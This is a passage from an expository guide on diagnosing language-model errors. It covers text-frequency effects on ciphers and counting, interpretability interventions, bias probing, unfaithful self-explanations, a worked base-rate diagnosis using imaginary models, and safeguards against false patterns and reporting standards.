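| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse alphabetical order: 32% |

(The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.)

Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so reversing an order is not hard for it in general. GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, which fits the theory less well because 13 was by far the most common shift in the researchers' sample of web text. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents from the sample.

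To test the effect of improbable answers, the researchers kept the shift at 13 and changed the sentences. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary news sentences, but only 13% after they replaced some words with unlikely ones and scrambled the word order.

The theory also predicts particular wrong answers. When the researchers changed one word in each news sentence to a similar but unlikely one, such as "own" to "owl", both models wrote the likely word more often than the correct one. GPT-4 could hardly decode text with a shift of 10, and sometimes produced famous quotations instead, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. The formula implies this kind of error when the coded letters carry very little information for the model.

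### Other explanations for the same errors

People can be sensitive to text probability too, so this sensitivity is not always a sign of non-human processing. A tired proofreader might also read "owl" as "own". The gap between shifts of 3 and 2 is better evidence, because a person who can decode one shift would probably know a method that works for all of them.

Both models correctly spelled more than 99% of 1,000 test words, so tokenization probably doesn't explain the results, even though these models receive chunks of words instead of letters. The effects of text frequency and tokenization are harder to separate in arithmetic. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) cites one study in which models calculated better with numbers that were common in their training text, and another in which accuracy depended on how the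 numbers were split into tokens. Common strings are more likely to have a token of their own, so an investigator should vary either frequency or tokenization while holding the other constant.

Length is a third possibility. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes errors on simple, repetitive tasks to small inaccuracies that accumulate as the text gets longer. Its formula closely fitted the accuracy of three models on eight tasks. Length can't explain the difference between shifts of 2 and 3, because the sentences were the same length, but it could lower accuracy on longer sentences regardless of how common they are.

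Text frequency doesn't explain every error. On Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday questions, controlling for how predictable the wording was barely weakened the link between models' results and people's. A one-standard-deviation increase in a model's preference for the right answer went with a 4.9-point increase in people's accuracy, compared with 5.0 points without that control.

### Do newer models still show the effect?

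McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. o1 did much better than earlier models on rare tasks, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. On the original tests, it scored about the same on common and rare versions of a task, partly because it got nearly everything right. A gap reappeared when the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began with the same letter.

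They also counted the tokens o1 used before answering. It scored 100% when joining first letters and 99.9% when joining second letters, but used far more tokens on the second task, so token counts can reveal a difference in difficulty that accuracy no longer shows.

Rare shifts are no longer a serious obstacle for reasoning models. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested models on seven-letter words in all 25 shifts. With a simple instruction, OpenAI's o3-mini decoded between 94% and 98%, depending on how much reasoning it did, compared with 44% for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model without reasoning training. The test used only strings that are common in text, so the results don't show whether improbable answers still cause trouble. Scores can also be misleading. Under a different instruction, o3-mini's accuracy at the highest reasoning setting fell from 98% to 25%, which the researchers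 attribute to incorrectly formatted answers.

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, compared English words with nonsense. GPT-4o, which wrote out its steps, decoded these shares correctly:

| Shift | English words | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 28% |
| 6 | 80% | 40% |
| 9 | 68% | 32% |

Musawi and Lu suggest that the model had memorised the coded forms of common words. That is plausible for a shift of 3, but the gap was still large for shifts of 6 and 9, and few web pages contain words coded with those shifts. A general preference for probable text explains the whole table better. However, each figure comes from only 25 texts, so the differences among the three nonsense results could be due to chance.

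Counting letters has become easy for many current models. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models answered five letter-counting questions 100 times each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were right every time, even without reasoning. GPT-5.4 without reasoning got one question wrong in all 100 runs and each of the others right in at least 90. Turning on reasoning fixed this consistent error and made the model right every time.

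Language models still have difficulty counting long lists of identical items. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count repeated symbols and measured how long a list could get before a model's answers were usually wrong. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. One leading model could count up to 89 letters separated by commas, but only 19 separated by section signs (§). The separator would make no difference to a person with a pencil, so this is good evidence of processing that people don't share. It is weaker evidence for the frequency theory, because a section sign is rarer than a comma but may also split into tokens differently. Past their limits, models often guessed round numbers, which also fits the frequency theory, but people who lose count do the same.

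A familiar question can also draw out a familiar answer that is wrong. In the original Monty Hall problem, the contestant should switch doors. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, wrote a version in which the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable "golden" sheep that the contestant wants. The host doesn't know that one sheep is special, and opens another door to show an ordinary sheep. There are two ways this can happen:

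- The contestant picked the golden sheep (probability 1/3), so the host had to show the ordinary one.
- The contestant picked the car (probability 1/3), and the host happened to show the ordinary sheep (probability 1/2). Together these have a probability of 1/6.

The first is twice as likely as the second, so the contestant should stay. Several of the models said to switch. Across a set of famous problems, disguising the wording reduced accuracy by more than 20% on average. Some of this drop may have occurred because the disguised questions were longer or more confusing, and a person who knew the original puzzle might also say to switch.

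The theory is that improbable tasks are harder for models, not impossible. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to several models without giving examples. The languages' rules went against common patterns in real text, yet each rule was clearly followed by at least one model. They conclude that models can act on the meaning of an instruction, though their output is still strongly pulled toward plausible text.

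### How to test an explanation inside a model

The frequency theory explains errors by what a model learned to do. Ku and colleagues place such theories at the first of three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for studying minds. The other two concern the method a system uses and the physical parts that carry it out. To study those, researchers look at a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each token as it passes through the model's layers. A typical investigation has four steps:

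1. **Find a candidate.** Compare activations on questions that do and don't produce the error, or switch off parts of the model one at a time to see which ones matter.
2. **Predict errors.** Work out what the part does, and so which questions it should affect and which wrong answers it should produce.
3. **Intervene.** Switch the part off or change its activations, and leave the question as it is.
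4. **Check that the effect is specific.** The predicted errors should change, other answers should not, and a random change of the same size should have less effect.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used this approach to study how Llama 3 and other open models do simple arithmetic. They found neurons that each responded to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and made matching answers more probable. For 226 − 68, for example, one group of neurons might raise the probability of answers between 150 and 180, and another might raise the probability of answers ending in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit both patterns, and other neurons could narrow these down. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one pattern, accuracy fell more on problems that matched the pattern than on others.

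Each of these neurons is a heuristic in the sense that it uses only part of the relevant information. But people don't subtract by combining dozens of partial clues, so the method as a whole is also qualitatively different from a person's. The same subtraction can therefore be correctly described as both heuristic and non-human.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar arrangement when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the answer at about 92. Another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

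This account suggests that if the rough estimate slipped below 90, the model would answer 85, the closest number ending in 5, which is exactly 10 too low. A person who forgot to carry the 1 would also answer 85. To tell the two errors apart, an investigator could use sums such as 32 + 47, which involve no carrying, so a person could not make that mistake. A model that combined a bad estimate with the right last digit could still be off by 10.

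Dai and Fan found a larger version of this error in Gemini 3.7 Flash. Of its 47 wrong counts beyond its limit, 32 were exactly 100 too low. The pattern remained when the model wrote its answer in words or as separate digits, so the format of the final number did not cause it. Dai and Fan could not look inside Gemini, and they note that the error may have occurred in its written reasoning.

### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

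Finding information inside a model does not show that the model uses it. Dai and Fan tested this on six open models. They trained a linear readout, which estimates the count from a weighted sum of activations. In the early layers, the rounded estimate was correct between 69% and 96% of the time.

They then changed the activations at the last token so that the readout gave a different count. The models' answers almost never changed, so the models did not get their answers from the count at that token, even though it was readable there. Shifting the same quantity across the positions of the counted items, around the middle layers, changed the answers in three of the six models. Replacing the activations for the last few items with those from another list also carried that list's count into the answer.

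### Do cognitive biases have their own representations?

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, looked for internal representations of four groups of biases in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The groups were social stereotypes, sensitivity to how information is presented, errors of judgment such as anchoring, and habits such as choosing the first option.

The researchers first trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell from a model's activations whether a prompt was meant to cause a bias. The probes were right more than 99% of the time, even in the earliest layer. But the researchers realised that the probes were detecting an instruction to think carefully, which appeared only in the neutral prompts.

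Huang and colleagues therefore wrote new prompts, half encouraging the model to trust a mental shortcut and half warning against it. The probes were now right 97.8% of the time on average, which they take as evidence that the models represent the biases internally.

But the new prompts still differed in wording, and the probes learned to identify which prompt a model had received rather than whether its answer was biased. The probes were again nearly perfect across most layers for three of the four groups. A probe can distinguish "trust this shortcut" from "don't trust this shortcut" without finding the cause of a bias.

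The next experiment was an intervention. The researchers calculated the average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt, which gives a direction v, and subtracted a multiple of it while the model was answering:

new activations = old activations − αv.

The share of biased answers fell by 26% to 32% at the best settings. A control experiment used 100 random directions, with α set to 1.5, to test whether the direction mattered. The table shows the fall in the share of biased answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

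| Group of biases | Llama, learned direction | Llama, random | Qwen, learned direction | Qwen, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 0.121 | 0.111 | 0.120 | 0.123 |
| Presentation | 0.116 | 0.087 | 0.117 | 0.100 |
| Stereotypes | 0.118 | 0.100 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Response habits | 0.130 | 0.145 | 0.120 | 0.122 |

Random directions worked about as well as the learned ones. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and the random directions did slightly better in three. The paper nevertheless describes the learned directions as consistently better. A direction learned from one group of biases worked almost as well on the others, with an average fall of 0.13, compared with 0.14 for its own group.

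The most likely explanation is that any large enough disturbance reduces measured bias. In preliminary tests with α at 1 or above, the models could no longer answer questions such as "What is the capital of France?" Such a model may give fewer biased answers because it gives fewer sensible answers of any kind. Llama kept its abilities on 25 standard tests when α was 0.1, but at that setting its bias fell by just 5% to 9%. Steering Qwen away from judgment biases lowered its average score on the same tests by 19 percentage points.

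Even a more specific effect would not identify the cause. A direction that makes a model more cautious might also stop it from habitually choosing the first option, but the habit could come from the order of options in its training data rather than a lack of caution. To show that a direction causes a bias, an investigator would also need evidence that the usual trigger activates the direction and that blocking this activation removes the bias.

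Researchers cannot yet explain a model's behavior completely. Ku and colleagues note that a network's solutions are billions of weighted connections, and that the methods it learns often have no obvious location. Even for simple counting, Dai and Fan found no place in any of their six models where the readout still gave the exact count once a list exceeded the model's limit.

### Can a model's own explanation be used instead?

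A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong, and most outside investigators can't check it against the activations of Claude, GPT or Gemini models. In the addition experiment, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It described the method taught in school, where you add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens, but the researchers had found no sign of that method in its activations. The model had probably learned to explain addition from text written by people, and learned to do addition separately.

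A chain of thought can influence the answer because it comes first, unlike an explanation written afterwards. The large gains from reasoning on ciphers and letter counting suggest that it often does. But even correct written steps don't always determine the answer. Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o to write out a table showing which letter stood for which, and then to use it. Its tables were correct, but only about 2% of its final answers were correct with a shift of 9. Similarly, in the games that tested depth of reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked out each step correctly but took the wrong number of steps. In both cases, someone who read only the written steps would have expected a correct answer.

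An investigator can test a chain of thought by intervening on it, just as with activations. Suppose a model is decoding a word and writes that the first coded letter stands for "c". The investigator changes this to "d" and lets the model continue. If the decoded word begins with "d", the model was relying on the written step. If it still begins with "c", the model either got the letter some other way or corrected the error without writing the correction down. Using nonsense words helps to separate these possibilities, because the rest of the word doesn't indicate which letter belongs there.

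## Combining the tests: a worked diagnosis

A made-up case shows how the tests fit together. It uses a problem from Tversky and Kahneman's research, which *The inverse fallacy and quantum formalism* (2007) reproduces. A cab was in a hit-and-run accident at night. In that city, 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and tests show that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Blue? The correct answer is

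(0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.12/0.29 = 41%.

The tempting answer is 80%, which ignores how rare Blue cabs are.

Recent models rarely make this error when the numbers are easy to find. Jhang gave six current model setups new base-rate problems with the numbers in a table, and all six gave nearly exact answers, so the four models below are imaginary. Suppose an investigator writes the problem in ten wordings and runs each one three times. The table shows one run of each wording.

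| Model | Ten answers (%) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| K | 80 (eight times), 78, 82 | 80 |
| L | 18, 25, 31, 36, 40, 42, 47, 52, 58, 65 | 41.4 |
| M | 7.8 (ten times) | 7.8 |
| N | 80 (five times), 41 (five times) | 60.5 |

### Look at the answers before averaging them

Model N gives the right answer half the time and ignores the base rate the other half. Its mean answer is 60.5%, but none of its answers is within 19 points of that. An investigator who saw only the mean might wrongly conclude that the model takes the base rate into account but gives it too little weight.

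People's answers look much the same. Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use Statistics*, gave people a version with a 25% base rate, where the correct answer is 57%. Depending on how the problem was described, 68% to 78% of answers fell on one of a few predicted values, such as the base rate, the witness's reliability or 50%, and hardly anyone answered near the mean.

Averages have misled psychologists before. According to one theory, children add 3 and 6 by counting up from the larger number, so the time they take should depend on the smaller one. Average times fitted this well, but Siegler found that the theory was wrong because children used several strategies, which the averages combined.

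An average can look correct even when almost none of the individual answers are close. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) asked models how far to trust a person who reported the colour of a chip. The reports were true 80% of the time, though the models did not know this. With little reasoning, GPT-5.6 Terra answered exactly 50% in 39% of sessions and 100% in 59%, which averages to about 80%.

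Ten runs are enough to reveal an even split like Model N's, but they could easily miss a method that a model rarely uses.

### Repeats and the split of error

The next step is to divide each model's squared error into bias and variance.

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1,492 | 1 | 0.00 |
| L | 0 | 193 | 1.00 |
| M | 1,128 | 0 | 0.00 |
| N | 366 | 380 | 0.51 |

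Noise is now an unlikely explanation for Models K and M, because their answers barely change between runs or wordings. A heuristic and non-human processing both remain possible. Noise is the leading explanation for Model L, because no single answer dominates and its answers centre on the correct value.

The investigator should also test Model L with other numbers, because noise near the end of the scale can look like a bias. If only 0.5% of cabs were Blue, the correct answer would be 2%, but bell-shaped noise of the same size, cut off at zero, would produce an average answer of about 7%.

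Model N switches between two distinct methods, so its figure of 0.51 does not mean it is half biased and half noisy. The three runs of each wording help show what makes it switch. If the wording determined the method, all three runs of a wording would agree. If each run picked a method at random, they would agree for only a quarter of the wordings. Suppose they agree for three of the ten. Then the method varies mostly between runs of the same wording, so the wording is probably not the cause. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) describes real models similarly, as mixing several strategies for the same problem with no separate variable that marks which one they are using.

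### Related judgments

The investigator now asks three more questions in separate calls: what share of cabs are Blue (15%), how likely the witness is to say "Blue" (29%), and how likely the cab is to be Blue if the witness says "Green" (4%). By the law of total probability, the answers should satisfy

share of Blue cabs = 0.29 × P(Blue if the witness says "Blue") + 0.71 × P(Blue if the witness says "Green").

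Suppose every model gets the 15% and the 29% right on average. Model K answers 80% and 20% to the two conditional questions, and those answers imply that 0.232 + 0.142, or about 37%, of cabs are Blue. Model M answers 7.8% and 4%, which together imply about 5%. Each model's implied figure contradicts its own answer of 15%, and the contradiction persists across wordings. Model L's answers are also inconsistent, but in a different direction each time.

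Model K reports the base rate as 15% when asked, so it probably did not overlook or misread that figure. This step does not distinguish a heuristic from unfamiliar processing, because Models K and M both fail.

Model N's results need careful interpretation because it may pick a method separately in each call. If it does, the implied share of Blue cabs will be 15% when it uses the correct method twice, 37% when it ignores the base rate twice, and 26% when it uses one of each, although neither method would produce 26% by itself.

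### Predicted wrong answers

Model K's 80% matches the best-known human error, but more than one rule produces this answer. A person may ignore the base rate or commit the inverse fallacy, which means confusing the chance that the witness says "Blue" if the cab is Blue with the chance that the cab is Blue if the witness says "Blue". A model could also just repeat a number from the question.

Changing the witness separates these rules. Suppose the witness recognises 90% of Blue cabs but also mistakes 30% of Green cabs for Blue.

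| Rule | Original problem | New witness |
|---|---|---|
| Use all the information correctly | 41% | 35% |
| Ignore the base rate | 80% | 75% |
| Repeat the witness's success rate for Blue cabs | 80% | 90% |
| Multiply that rate by the base rate | 12% | 14% |
| Repeat the base rate | 15% | 15% |
| Treat both colours as equally likely | 50% | 50% |

People do make the other mistakes in the table. *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior* (2021) found answers of 50%, 12%, 15% and 20% to the cab problem, besides the popular 80%. Bordalo and colleagues found that many people multiply the two numbers when the question does not mention the alternative.

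Suppose Model K answers 75% in 27 of 30 runs with the new witness. This counts against the inverse fallacy and simple copying, which leaves a heuristic that ignores the base rate. Model M's answer of 7.8% matches no known human error, so Model M is less likely to share a heuristic with people, though it could still be following a rule that nobody has thought of.

An answer that matches a number in the question is, by itself, weak evidence that the model copied the number. Qwen3-8B answered with a number close to a percentage in the text in 14 of 32 answers to base-rate problems written as stories. Jhang warns that such matches do not show copying.

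Varying the base rate gives another check. In log-odds, the correct answer to the original problem is

log-odds of the base rate + ln(0.80/0.20).

If we plot a model's answers against the base rate, both in log-odds, the slope should be 1 for a model that uses the correct method and 0 for one that ignores the base rate. Averaging Model N's answers on this scale would give a slope of 0.5, which again looks like a model that gives the base rate half its proper weight, so the investigator should fit the two clusters separately.

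If two explanations still predict the same answer, new evidence may separate them. Suppose a second, equally reliable witness says the cab was Green. The two reports cancel out, so the correct answer returns to 15%, while a model that ignores the base rate should answer 50%. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to show that models can give equal answers but have different beliefs. Models saw either a list of 64 coin flips or a summary of the same flips, and the study matched cases where the models' estimates were equal. After 16 more flips, one estimate usually moved further than the other, by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5 in five of six models.

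### More computation

The investigator next tells each model to write out the calculation. Suppose these are the results over 30 runs:

- Model K answers 41% in 28 runs.
- Model L's answers still centre on 41%, but their standard deviation falls from 14 points to 3.
- Model M answers 7.8% in 26 runs.
- Model N answers 41% in 29 runs.

The results for Models K and N are consistent with a shortcut that saves computation. But the instruction may have helped only by drawing attention to the base rate. Bordalo and colleagues attribute people's errors to selective attention, which can cause mistakes even when the calculation is easy. A control prompt could restate the base rate just before the question and tell the model to answer immediately. If Model K still answers 80%, attention alone is a less likely explanation, and limited computation remains a possible one. Model M's result is evidence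 against limited computation.

In Jhang's tests on four real models, telling the models to work through the arithmetic cut the average error on base-rate problems from 5.05 to 0.76 percentage points. Asking for several estimates in one answer raised it to 7.75, and asking for a weight with each estimate raised it to 10.51, so asking for several estimates in one answer can't replace separate runs. More reasoning does not always help. In Arnold and colleagues' experiment, it raised the share of sessions in which Claude Sonnet 5 treated a report as worthless from 8% to 23%.

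### Text frequency

Model M remains unexplained. The investigator changes the witness's reliability slightly, which should change the correct answer only slightly.

| Witness's reliability | Correct answer | Model K | Model M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 40% | 79% | 40% |
| 80% | 41% | 80% | 7.8% |
| 81% | 43% | 81% | 43% |

Model M can solve the problem but fails when the reliability is exactly 80%, which points to unfamiliar processing.

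The value of the wrong answer suggests that Model M may be repeating the answer to a widely used textbook problem. In that problem, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a test detects 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is 0.008/(0.008 + 0.095) = 7.8%. The investigator could test this explanation by using 80% in problems about other subjects. Tokenization is a less likely cause, because 79, 80 and 81 are all two-digit numbers, but the investigator would need to check how the model's tokenizer splits them.

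Model K makes the same mistake at all three values, which counts against text frequency as the cause of its error.

### From results to a diagnosis

| Pattern of results | Diagnosis | Confidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable wrong answer that a heuristic also predicts on new questions; calculation fixes it (Model K) | Heuristic | Fairly high | Require a written calculation |
| Answers scattered around the truth, with no favourite (Model L) | Noise | High, if the pattern holds for other numbers | Average separate runs and wordings |
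| Stable wrong answer that people do not give, and that depends on a feature they ignore (Model M) | Unfamiliar processing | Moderate | Avoid the feature, or use a calculator or a different model |
| Two or more clusters, each matching a rule (Model N) | Mixture of methods | High that there are several, low about what selects them | Prompt for the better method |
| Scattered answers with a mean shifted away from the end of the scale | Undecided: noise or a deliberate adjustment | Low | Compare the variance at different points on the scale; do not rely on averaging |
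| Stable wrong answer that two rules predict | Undecided between the rules | Low | Write a question on which they differ |
| Stable wrong answer that matches no rule or feature | Undecided, though not noise between runs | Low | Check the answer key, then look for features on new questions |

The wrong remedy can make things worse. Averaging ten of Model L's runs reduces its typical error from 14 points to about 4, but taking its most common answer would not help, because all ten answers in the table are different. For Model K, averaging and voting both return 80%. Model N is right half the time, but the average of its answers is always wrong, and a vote is equally likely to pick either of its two answers.

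### Patterns that appear by chance

An investigator might find Model M's weakness by checking many properties of the questions, such as whether the reliability is 80% or whether the story mentions a court, but such a search also finds false patterns. If 20 independent properties have no effect, the chance that at least one passes a test at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, offer a safeguard called JANUS. It has five steps:

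1. List the yes-or-no properties to test before looking at the errors, and divide the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. In the discovery set, subtract the error rate without each property from the error rate with it.
3. Shuffle the yes-or-no labels among the questions to create decoys, which are properties with no real link to the errors, and calculate the same difference for each decoy.
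4. Choose the lowest threshold at which the estimated share of false patterns is at most 10%.
5. Report a property only if the holdout set shows a difference in the same direction of at least 10 percentage points.

The estimate in step 4 is

(number of properties × share of decoys that pass) / number of properties that pass.

Suppose there are 10 properties and 200 decoys. At a threshold of 25 points, 6 properties and 4 decoys pass, so the estimate is (10 × 0.02)/6 = 3%. At 15 points, 7 properties and 20 decoys pass, and the estimate rises to (10 × 0.1)/7 = 14%. Only the 25-point threshold is acceptable.

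The researchers tried this on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, with 160 questions that required finding a code in a set of linked tables. The model's error rate was 65% when the path from project to code took three lookups and 7.5% when it took one. JANUS confirmed six patterns, but five involved the longer path and probably reflect the same weakness. In one error, the model returned the result of the first lookup, as we would expect if it had stopped early.

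JANUS confirmed nothing on samples from two public tests. One candidate from a separate analysis of LongBench v2, a test of long documents, shows why the holdout set matters. The error rate was 36 points lower on questions with many names in the text, but only 5 points lower in the holdout set.

When the researchers shuffled the errors so that no pattern was real, JANUS still confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of trials with the LongBench settings. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for testing many patterns, did so in 1.4% with the same holdout check. Benjamini-Hochberg also found the same six patterns as JANUS in the table task, so it looks like the better default. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced JANUS's false-report rate to about 4%.

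JANUS also misses most moderate effects in samples this small. In simulations, it confirmed a real difference of 10 points less than 4% of the time, and its detection rate reached 80% only for differences of about 36 to 47 points. Finding no effect therefore does not show that a model's errors are random.

### What a report should state

Someone who wants to check a diagnosis needs to know:

- the exact model version, the dates, and the temperature, reasoning and tool settings
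- every prompt, including the wordings and option orders, and the number of runs of each
- the answer key, and the rule for deciding whether an answer is human-like
- every answer, including refusals and answers that the scoring program could not read
- the distribution of answers to each question, as well as the averages
- which predictions and thresholds the investigator fixed in advance
- every pattern the investigator tested, including those that failed
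- which explanations still fit the results

Refusals matter because they may not be random. In Arnold and colleagues' study, a safety filter blocked 66% of Claude Fable 5.1's sessions when the prompt described the person reporting the chip as Black, and 41% when it described them as white. An analysis of only the completed sessions would not show this difference. Scoring programs also make mistakes. When Potash improved the program that extracted probabilities from models' replies, the recorded value changed for 125 of Claude Haiku 5.5's answers.

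Jhang's study shows the value of deciding on the analysis in advance. Before collecting the main data, Jhang published 45 planned tests, the smallest effect that would matter in each, and a rule for missing answers. Twelve tests gave significant results. One was no longer significant after Jhang assumed the worst case for a single missing item out of 90, and only one of the remaining 11 effects was clearly larger than the minimum set in advance.
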